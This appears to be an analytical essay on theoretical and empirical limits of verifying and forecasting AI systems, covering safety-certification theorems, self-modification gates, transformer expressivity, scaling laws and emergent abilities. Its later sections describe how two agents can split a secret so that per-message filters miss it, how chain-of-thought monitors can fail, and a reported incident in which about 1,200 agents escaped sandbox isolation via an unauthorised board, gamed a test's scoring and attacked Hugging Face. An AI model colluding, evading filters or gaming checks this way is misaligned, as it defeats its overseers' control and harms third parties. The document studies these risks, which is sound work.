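Pérez-Acle proves a general criterion for rules about visible behaviour. Evidence can confirm every program in a category only if, for each one, some finite record of its behaviour shows that it belongs there whatever happens later. Any such rule must either permit or forbid a program that never does anything visible. The category containing that program can't be fully confirmed, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act.

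He therefore advises people who write rules to require a program to do something observable, such as publish a signed statement before it acts, because someone can confirm compliance by watching one run. The advice is sound, but it applies mainly to paperwork. People mostly want a safe AI never to do certain things, and a signed statement doesn't establish that it never will.

The theorem depends on requiring complete rulebooks in a language that can express any computation. A gatekeeper can still clear a particular program, as the proof about `add` shows. Gatekeepers already take advantage of this. The Linux operating system has a verifier that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. The Ethereum payment network limits the computation in each transaction, so none can run forever.

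The theorem no longer applies on a finite machine. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 possible models with three states by following each one until it stopped or repeated a state. Of these, 1,850 obey the rule about the forbidden command and 894 break it. He could also classify all of them for the other two rules.

He also measured what share of safe models a gatekeeper would admit using a simpler test, which admits a model only if the forbidden command appears nowhere in it. This test never admits a bad model. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For the rule about secrets, the corresponding test admits only models that publish nothing, and the share of safe models it admitted fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. So crude tests reject a larger share of safe models as machines grow, while exact classification soon takes too long.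 Larger systems need a method between the two, such as a proof that uses the design of the particular program.

### Guarantees for every possible machine

Gumbau Mezquita accepts the claim by Melo and colleagues that someone could exhaustively check one fixed system with finite memory. But he argues that an AGI needs a guarantee that covers every finite hardware configuration, because it may move to new hardware when it modifies itself.

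He bases this on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No procedure can list all the statements in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", that are true in every finite structure. Grids and networks are examples of such structures. The proof represents a Turing machine's run as a grid, with time along one side and the tape along the other. A first-order statement can describe the machine's starting position, its rules and the fact that it halts. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if the machine halts. A procedure that could confirm every true claim of the form "no finite structure fits this description" could therefore confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it never halts.

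The theorem shows that no procedure works for every statement, but it does not rule out any particular guarantee. The clipped program's output stays between 0 and 10 on every machine that executes its last line correctly, however much memory the machine has, and nobody has to check the machines one by one. Concluding from the theorem that no AI can have a guarantee for every machine repeats the mistake of treating a limit on checking arbitrary programs as a limit on checking a particular one.

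Gumbau Mezquita claims that verification of a single finite machine is decidable but PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for PSPACE-hard problems. His example is chess, which has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴, but too many for anyone to search.

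Finding the best move in chess is hard, but some questions about chess are easy. A bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, because all the squares on a diagonal have the same colour. This proof covers every possible game and requires no search. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that not every specification is hard to verify either. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast in every case. A verifier that may refuse gives up completeness, and he lists proof-carrying code as one way to do this. But the AI then can't take safe actions whose proofs would be too long.

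### Must an AGI be Turing-complete?

Gumbau Mezquita applies these results to AGI by assuming that general intelligence requires both open-ended self-modification and Turing-completeness, the ability to compute anything a Turing machine can. He associates narrow AI, by contrast, with restricted kinds of mathematics in which a procedure can settle every statement.

Turing-completeness is a poor test of generality. Rule 110 is Turing-complete but is not intelligent in any ordinary sense. Chess programs are narrow, even though people write them in the same general-purpose languages as other software. Generality does not seem to require Turing-completeness either. Every physical computer has finite memory and so falls short of a Turing machine, but people have finite memory too. Since most definitions of AGI refer to what people can do, it is hard to see why an AGI would need infinite memory.

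The argument would fail even if the assumption were true. His central principle, the Expressivity Invariant, is that any system expressive enough to be an AGI is too expressive for an algorithm to certify its safety. But with unlimited memory, the clipped program with an interpreter inside can run even a program that keeps rewriting itself, and its output still stays in range. No general method can determine some properties of such a system, but safety need not be one of them.

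The assumption about self-modification has a different problem. Gumbau Mezquita treats a system as narrow once the function it computes stops changing, but a system can compute a fixed function without being narrow in the usual sense. An interpreter always computes the same function, yet it can do anything that any program can do, given the right input. A language model with fixed parameters can also learn, by writing notes and reading them later. Its behaviour then changes, even though the function from its whole history of inputs to its next output stays the same.

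### Certifying the next version

The most interesting part of the paper concerns systems that do keep changing. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a procedure Φ that takes the text of any program and produces the text of its next version. He asks whether a step preserves the program's status, so that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can answer this for every program if three conditions hold:

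- What the next version does depends only on what the current version does, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these conditions, "keeps its status" is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so the result follows from Rice's theorem.

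He then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe, even when we know that the current one is. His own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer on every input, and Φ replaces each program with a version that can answer only when the input is 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and a one-line program that always outputs "unsafe" predicts this correctly. Finding out whether the current version is safe is hard, but it was already hard without self-modification.

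The conclusion would hold for a different Φ. Suppose that "safe" means "answers request 0", and that each new version treats request 0 as the old version treated request 1. The new version is then safe exactly when the old one answers request 1. No algorithm can determine this for every program, even if we know that the program answers request 0. So even when a program starts out safe, some kinds of self-modification are unpredictable in general, while others are easy to predict.

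Developers can choose which kinds of change a system may make to itself. If a system may rewrite everything in the clipped program except the last line, which does the clipping, it can keep producing versions that compute something new forever, and every output will stay between 0 and 10. The proof uses an invariant, as proofs about loops do. The first version has the clip, and no change can remove it. This contradicts the paper's claim that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Gumbau Mezquita says that his theorem may not apply if a system can change itself only in certain permitted ways, and that such a system loses some capacity to improve. Like Ellen's informal version of the argument, the paper leaves open how much it loses.

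Another of his theorems concerns using one AI to supervise another. He assumes that an adequate supervisor must be a self-modifying AGI, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. A small, fixed proof checker like the one Tegmark and Omohundro describe doesn't need an AI supervisor, because people can inspect it. The hard part is getting the AI, or anyone else, to produce the proof.

### Accepting only improvements

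Developers usually want a new version to be better as well as safe. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a gate that compares the current program with a proposed replacement and must always decide whether to accept it. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. They prove that no gate can accept every replacement that raises the score and reject all others. They say this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

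Their second theorem concerns an easier task than judging every proposal. The gate only has to pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one, and it can read the code that generates the list. No procedure can do this for every generator. Randomness doesn't help with the original task either. If a gate that flipped coins were right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs, an ordinary program could try all the possible coin flips and take the more common answer, which would always be right.

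Moser and colleagues also published a version of their main theorems for the proof assistant Lean, so there is less reason to doubt the proofs than those in most preprints. Whether the theorems apply to real systems depends on their assumptions. If each test lasts a fixed number of steps and the list of proposals is finite, the gate can try every proposal and pick one that does better in the tests, but this guarantees improvement only in the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each update raises the test score and lowers the true score. They do not claim that this is typical, but it shows that a time limit makes the gate possible without ensuring that the system really improves.

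A gate that may refuse updates has a better guarantee. If it accepts only updates that come with a valid proof of improvement, it never accepts a bad one, provided the specification is right. It will also reject some good updates, and the practical question is how many.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) offers one way to make this precise. For the *n*th proposed change, let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the chance that the gate accepts it if it is a safe improvement. The paper requires two things of a gate that operates forever:

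Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition keeps the total risk finite, and the second ensures that improvements never stop. If δₙ is always 1 per cent and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it correctly rejects 1,000 unsafe proposals in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If δₙ is instead 0.01/*n*², the risks add up to about 0.016, so the gate has at most a 1.6 per cent chance of ever accepting an unsafe change. The second condition allows the acceptance rate to fall, but not too quickly. A rate of 1/*n* meets the condition because its sum is infinite, but 1/*n*² falls too fast, with a sum of only about 1.64.

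The paper reports impossibility results for some gates and constructions that work for others. If the specification is right, a gate that requires valid proofs has δₙ = 0, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how often the system can find improvements and prove that they are improvements. For a system that will change itself a thousand times before it is retired, both sums are finite whatever the gate does. Its developers would need to know how large the sums are, which they can't learn from the two conditions.

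### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most sweeping claim, that making AI safe through machine learning is a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for complex behaviour. According to Yao, teaching a system to be safe would require examples that cover every rule in every context, which nobody could produce without such a list.

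But people can state a rule without listing the cases it covers. The specification of sorting, for example, covers infinitely many lists. Training can also produce a rule that goes beyond the examples, such as the algorithm researchers extracted from the network that had learned to add.

Yao presents five further results as confirmation. One is that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that a policy chosen at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But developers don't choose policies at random, and a set with measure zero can still have members that are easy to find. For example, pairs of equal numbers have measure zero among all pairs of real numbers, yet (2, 2) is one. The measure also depends on the network's design. If a network ends by clipping its output to a required range, the output stays in that range whatever the network's parameters are. Another result is that verifying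 safety is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard in the worst case as the network problems that Katz and colleagues studied. They were still able to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

The rest of the argument depends on a theorem that does not follow from its stated assumptions. According to the theorem, the acceptable "alignment error" must fall to zero as AI becomes more capable, because society tolerates less and less risk of catastrophe. Yao defines alignment error as the share of inputs on which a system does any harm, and a catastrophe as harm above some critical level. A system that did trivial harm on 0.1 per cent of inputs and never caused a catastrophe would satisfy any limit on the risk of catastrophe, however strict, but its alignment error would stay at 0.1 per cent. When Yao posted the paper in June 2025, a machine-checked version of its core theorems was still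 in progress. This theorem could not be verified in a proof assistant without a stronger assumption that links small errors to catastrophes.

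## Does a limit proved for one model hold for the system built around it?

Yao and Gumbau Mezquita tried to prove that people can't verify an advanced AI. Other theorems are about limits on what an AI can do, and their proofs usually cover a network on its own. The systems people use also have a written record of their work, tools, and sometimes other AIs to work with. A proven limit can sound reassuring, because a network that can't carry out a long calculation presumably can't carry out a long plan either, but the limit may not hold for the whole system.

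### The depth of one forward pass

A transformer with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of computation on its input, whether the input has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, and each position can draw only on results from the layer below. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer input therefore adds calculations to each round but doesn't add rounds. This design makes transformers fast to train, because graphics processors are good at doing many small calculations at once.

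Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that the speed limits what a forward pass can compute. They showed that a circuit of simple gates can reproduce the forward pass, with each gate comparing the number of 1s among its inputs with a threshold. The circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest path through its gates, stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

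TC⁰ includes multiplying long numbers and sorting lists. It appears to exclude many problems in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples of such problems include solving systems of linear equations and planning a series of actions.

The exclusion rests on several assumptions, and the first is an unproved conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody knows whether TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Most experts think it doesn't. If they are wrong, a model may be able to solve linear equations in one pass.

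The theorem also concerns exact answers for inputs of every length, so a network may still do well on the lengths that people use. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how long an input a transformer with a given number of layers can handle, on problems that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading its input once. A transformer with 32 layers can handle inputs of up to 107 symbols, and one with 80 layers can handle about 440,000. Each doubling of the length therefore takes about four extra layers. These figures assume well-chosen weights, which training may not find.

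Finally, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* assumes that the network doesn't read its own earlier output. Language models do this all the time.

### Writing out intermediate steps

A language model writes a token, adds it to its input and runs again. If it writes out its working before the answer (a chain of thought), each token adds a forward pass that can build on the earlier ones. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that how much the same kind of network gains from this depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length, *n*. The last row of the table comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

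| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* (ten or so for an input of 1,000 tokens) | Little more |
| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can compute |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

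The proofs for the larger classes show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the network writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. For the next step, the network needs the symbol at the machine's current position:

1. It adds up all the recorded moves to find that position.
2. It looks for the most recent earlier step at which the machine was in the same place.
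3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote then.

A few layers are enough for this, however long the computation runs, because the growing text serves as the tape. The proofs use an idealised form of attention, and the numbers inside the network slowly gain digits as the text gets longer. The proofs also show only that suitable networks exist.

### Tracking a sequence of swaps

A problem in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows the difference between one pass and many. Five balls, A to E, lie in places 1 to 5. Someone swaps the balls in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 5. The task is to say where each ball ends up.

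Writing down the row after each swap gives CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA and finally ADEBC. Each row depends only on the previous row and one instruction, so a network can produce it in one forward pass. A thousand swaps take a thousand rows, but the last row is no harder to work out than the first.

A network that must answer at once can't write down the rows, but it can save time by combining the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together move A from place 1 to place 5, E from 5 to 3, and C from 3 to 1. The network can combine all the other pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps need ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a million need 20. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore has too few rounds once the list of swaps is long enough. For four balls or fewer, there is a method whose number of rounds stays fixed however many swaps there are.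 Nobody knows such a method for five balls, and most experts believe that none exists.

Many practical tasks contain this problem. Merrill and colleagues show that a list of chess moves can encode it when each move is written only as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. They also give a short Python program as an example. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves a similar result for following five or more objects in a video.

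He and colleagues trained small transformers on a closely related problem with 60 possible answers. Networks that had to answer without intermediate steps could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight. Networks that wrote down the result of every move were right at every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced these written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as guessing. Networks that wrote down only some of the results also did no better than guessing.

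Larger models without special training for the task did much worse. He and colleagues described the problem in words to Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. Even with its full chain of thought, it was right only 62 per cent of the time after four moves and 29 per cent after eight. So we can't use the theorems about intermediate steps to predict what a particular trained model will do.

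Models did better in earlier tests, but on an easier problem. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, asked models to follow up to ten swaps among three people standing in a line. GPT-4o was almost always right. The older GPT-3.5 was close to guessing after two swaps, and writing out its reasoning helped only a little. The limit on one pass does not apply to as few as three objects, so GPT-3.5's failures come from its training rather than from that limit.

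The limit does hold for a component that works in only one pass. For example, a developer might use a single-pass classifier to check another model's reasoning. He and colleagues show that such a classifier can check a chain of thought if each step follows simply from earlier ones, much as a small program can check a long proof. If the chain skips the hard part, the classifier would have to do that part itself, and one pass may not be enough.

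The same limit could help people who monitor AI. On a problem like the swaps, once the sequence is too long for one pass, a model must do the extra work in the text it writes, where a monitor can look for it. But He and colleagues note that their proofs hold even if the text is unreadable or doesn't give the model's true reasons.

### Adding memory and tools

An agent can also store results outside the model and run other programs. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) studies what such tools add to recurrent networks with a fixed amount of memory. A tool with only a fixed number of states adds almost nothing, but one very simple tool with unlimited memory is enough to make the network and tool together Turing-complete.

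Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for transformers in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. When a transformer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, its codes for different positions start to repeat on long enough inputs, and small attention weights get rounded to zero. No single network of the kind they study can therefore do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its steps. They then build an agent in which one transformer chooses the next step, another carries it out, and simple programs copy text into and out of a memory. For every Turing machine, some agent of this kind computes the same thing.

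Turning a model into an agent also changes what people can prove about it. Sälzer and colleagues showed that a procedure can decide whether any input makes a given fixed-precision transformer encoder accept. The same transformers can run any program if they are given unlimited memory. Rice's theorem then applies again, so no procedure can decide every such question about every agent. People can still prove a limit on the agent's outputs if the memory can't alter that limit.

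To test whether the difference appears in practice, Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. Each model either answered in a single response, with room for reasoning, or worked as an agent that did one operation at a time and stored the resulting expression. The agents' tools did no arithmetic, so the stored expression was the only real help. On expressions with 30 operations, the agents' accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher than that of single responses. The agents sometimes did worse on short expressions, because an error in any of their many small steps makes the answer wrong.

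### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute about the limits of reasoning models began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They tested models on puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river. A simulator checked every move.

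Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, with similar models that don't. On the easiest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond some size, which differed between puzzles, both kinds failed every time. The researchers took this to show that both kinds have the same fundamental limitations.

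A reply appeared within days. The acknowledgements of *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) credit Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check its main objections for themselves:

- A tower of *N* disks needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one. That is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens a move, the longer list would take more than 300,000 tokens, while the models could write at most 64,000.
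- Some of the river puzzles have no solution. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't cross under the rules, yet the test counted the models' answers as failures.
- The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution that follows a simple rule, whereas the river puzzle has a short one that takes some searching to find.

The reply also reports that several models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, so they evidently knew the method even if they couldn't write out all the moves.

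The first two objections show that the largest puzzles were a bad test, but they don't explain every failure. Shojaee and colleagues found that one model could solve a tower needing 31 moves but failed on a solvable river puzzle with three pairs, which needs only 11. Giving the models the method for the tower didn't help much. The third objection explains why 11 moves can be harder than 31, but anyone who raises it also concedes that the models were bad at searching.

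A total collapse in accuracy on longer tasks is also weaker evidence of a fundamental limit than it looks, because it can happen even if the model is no worse at any single move. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake about 36 per cent of the time, but 32,767 moves less than once in 100 trillion attempts.

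Changing the system can remove such errors without improving the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used a small model that doesn't write long chains of thought to solve the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the current position and a rule for choosing the next move, and the system accepted a move only after it had gained a clear lead in repeated votes. The researchers supplied the rule and divided up the work, so the result doesn't show that the model can plan, but it does show that the puzzle size at which a model fails alone can be a very poor guide to what a system using that model can do.

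### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim a much broader limit in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that no practical method can create human-like intelligence by learning from data, however good the data and the computers are. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Imagine an engineer who can draw as many perfect examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them.
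2. She wants a learning method that finds, in polynomial time, a program of limited length that matches human behaviour. To make her task easier, the program needs to do only slightly better than chance.
3. If her method always worked, it could distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data on which no short program does better than chance.
4. That problem is NP-hard, or at least as hard as the NP-complete problems that arise in verifying networks. So her method almost certainly doesn't exist.

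In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replies that the third step requires a method that works for data from any source a fast program can imitate, while the engineer only needs one that works for human behaviour. The proof doesn't show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest of those sources.

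For example, a source could take a message and output its encryption under a secret key. The program that does this is short, but if the cipher is good, nobody can learn to predict its output from examples. A method would have to break the cipher to learn everything, but not to learn how people talk. Human language clearly has patterns that a learner can use, since language models predict the next word far better than chance. Inferring that AI can't succeed because no method can learn everything is the same mistake as inferring from Rice's theorem that nobody can prove anything about a particular program.

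Guerzhoy thinks the proof would be hard to repair. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove things about it, and account for which kinds of patterns a given learning method finds easily. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown that AGI is inevitable.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, still argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They also dismiss rising test scores, partly because test questions can leak into the training data. That is a fair criticism of some tests, but their main argument has a gap, because a machine can do a task well without an accurate model of a person doing it, as chess programs do. An AI also doesn't need to meet a strict definition of general intelligence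 to cause serious harm, so even a valid proof that AGI is impossible would leave many of the risks in place.

### When safe parts form an unsafe system

A system can also be unsafe even though each of its parts passes a safety test. Suppose that two agents know the code 7306, and a filter blocks any message that reveals it. The first agent sends four random digits, say 2941. The second sends 5465, chosen so that adding the two messages digit by digit and dropping any tens gives the code (9 + 4 gives 3, for example). Each message alone is four random digits, so no filter that examines the messages separately can detect the code, however much computing power it has. Anyone who has both messages can add them and recover the code in seconds.

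The filter fails because the specification concerns what the two messages reveal together. When engineers divide up a proof, they handle this problem with contracts that state what each part may assume about the others. A test of one agent in isolation leaves out those assumptions.

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised shared message board.

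OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. A passage quoted in an online discussion of the investigation shows one agent recognising the activity as malicious and deciding not to take part, but the attack went ahead without that agent.

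A shared board makes each agent more likely to learn an exploit, even if no agent becomes more capable or more willing to cheat. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering an exploit on its own. A tester who watches one agent will almost certainly not see it happen. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one discovers the exploit is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent, and that agent can then share it with all the others in one message. The agents can also divide up work that would be too long for any one of them.

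The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate at this scale without permission. It is weaker evidence that agents that were safe alone became unsafe together, because some of them might have cheated or attacked on their own. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to run the same agents on the same test with no way to communicate. Either way, a safety case for a single agent would have depended on the false assumption that the sandbox kept out messages from the other agents.

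## How well do experiments on small models predict larger ones?

Nobody can yet prove much about a frontier model, and developers can't test one until they have paid to train it, so they experiment on smaller models and extrapolate. A smaller model has fewer learned numbers, called parameters, and is usually trained on less data with less computation. Small and large language models are often similar in design and in the kind of text they are trained on. This makes small models a more promising basis for conclusions about large ones than simple programs such as an if-else statement.

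### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how the loss changes as a model grows. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common form:

L = E + A/*p*ᵃ + B/*d*ᵇ

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *d* is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to results from models already trained. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and the other two terms shrink as parameters and data increase. If *a* is 0.3, for example, using ten times as many parameters roughly halves the second term, since 10⁰·³ is about 2.

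OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, the company predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of the training data. It used the formula L(C) = *a*C*ᵇ* + *c*, where C is the computation spent on training and *b* is negative, fitted to models trained by the same methods with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The prediction was highly accurate.

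Such a long extrapolation can work because a small error in the fit produces only a modest error in the forecast. Suppose the fit implies that each tenfold increase in computation removes 20 per cent of the loss above *c*. After four such increases, 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of that loss would remain. If the true reduction is 22 per cent, about 37 per cent would remain. But the formula describes a pattern in measurements, and no agreed theory explains where it should stop holding.

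Researchers can also fit a scaling law badly. Two influential studies disagreed about how to use a larger training budget. The first, published in 2020, concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, while the second, published in 2022, concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the first study trained their models on too little data. Later work traced the disagreement to differences in method, including how carefully each team had chosen its hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that developers fix before training).

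Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning matters by fitting a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checking it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were much harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, about 8 per cent of random combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. Some apparent differences between small and large models may therefore come from poor tuning of the small ones. The researchers warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound when extrapolating an exact loss. They are more confident in comparisons, such as which of two designs improves more with size.

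### From loss to abilities

People who assess risks care about what a model can do, which its loss doesn't measure directly. OpenAI also successfully forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out that performance on a single problem could get worse as models grew, even though the average improved smoothly.

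Other tasks are less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores relate to loss. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

One reason for the irregularity is that developers keep training a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments, but that this later training makes models with similar pretraining budgets differ widely. It therefore compares many existing models grouped by pretraining computation, without trying to model each developer's later training. A forecast for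 a frontier model based only on pretraining may miss gains from a new post-training method.

Another approach is to forecast a model's loss and then predict its abilities from that loss. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models pretrained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. This approach is useful for choosing between designs, but less so for predicting abilities that no existing model has, because nobody has observed the loss at which they appear.

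### Emergent abilities

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when accuracy rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion, so the threshold differed between model families.

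A second example shows that people can misread the cause of a failure. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the design change they had proposed.

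Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is right, a developer can test every model up to a certain size, find no dangerous ability, and learn little about whether the next larger model will have one.

### The scoring objection

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model's errors are independent, and the model gets credit only if every step is right. Its chance of success is then its accuracy per step raised to the power of 50.

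| Accuracy per step | Steps right on average | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 of 50 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 49.5 of 50 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 of 50 | 95% |

The error rate falls steadily, by a factor of ten with each row, and the average number of correct steps hardly changes. But someone who looked only at completed tasks would see a model go from almost useless to fairly reliable between one row and the next.

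Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* explains that many claimed jumps in ability were measured with scores that are harsher on small models, and that the jumps disappeared under fairer scores. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 29 ways of scoring and found that most showed no emergent abilities. They also produced a jump on purpose by scoring networks that reconstruct pictures with a discontinuous measure instead of the usual continuous measure of error.

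If the objection is right, researchers can forecast the jump by measuring small models' accuracy on single steps, extrapolating it to larger models, and raising the result to the power of 50. Testing small models on whole tasks would work badly, because a model with 90 per cent accuracy per step has about a 60 per cent chance of completing none of 100 50-step tasks. The tester would probably record a zero and have nothing to extrapolate.

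The jump still matters despite this objection. If a cyberattack needs 50 correct steps, an attacker gains little from a model that manages 45, so completed tasks are the right thing to count, and the rise from 0.5 to 61 per cent is a real change in what the attacker can do. The calculation also depends on the assumption that the steps are independent. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes will do better than the figures in the table, and those that build on an early mistake may do worse at the later steps.

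Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring problem in 2022. On six of the tasks with jumps, they found that loss improved with model size while accuracy stayed near zero or at the level of guessing. But they noted that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps whose probabilities multiply. They also couldn't tell from the loss when accuracy would start to rise. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei adds that for one task, transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss curve itself bends sharply.

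A smooth score can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used for multiple-choice questions. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer, so lower is better. Take questions with four options, each equally often correct:

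- A model that always gives option A a probability of 100 per cent scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5.
- A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 every time.

The second score is twice as good, although neither model has used the question. The paper reports that some abilities still appear abruptly under continuous scores, once a model's loss falls below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, where using a different score did not remove the jump.

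I think the scoring objection explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. It is most useful when someone has identified a quantity that improves gradually before the jump and knows how the ability depends on it. Finding such a quantity after the jump is much easier, but it doesn't help a developer who had to decide beforehand whether to train the model.

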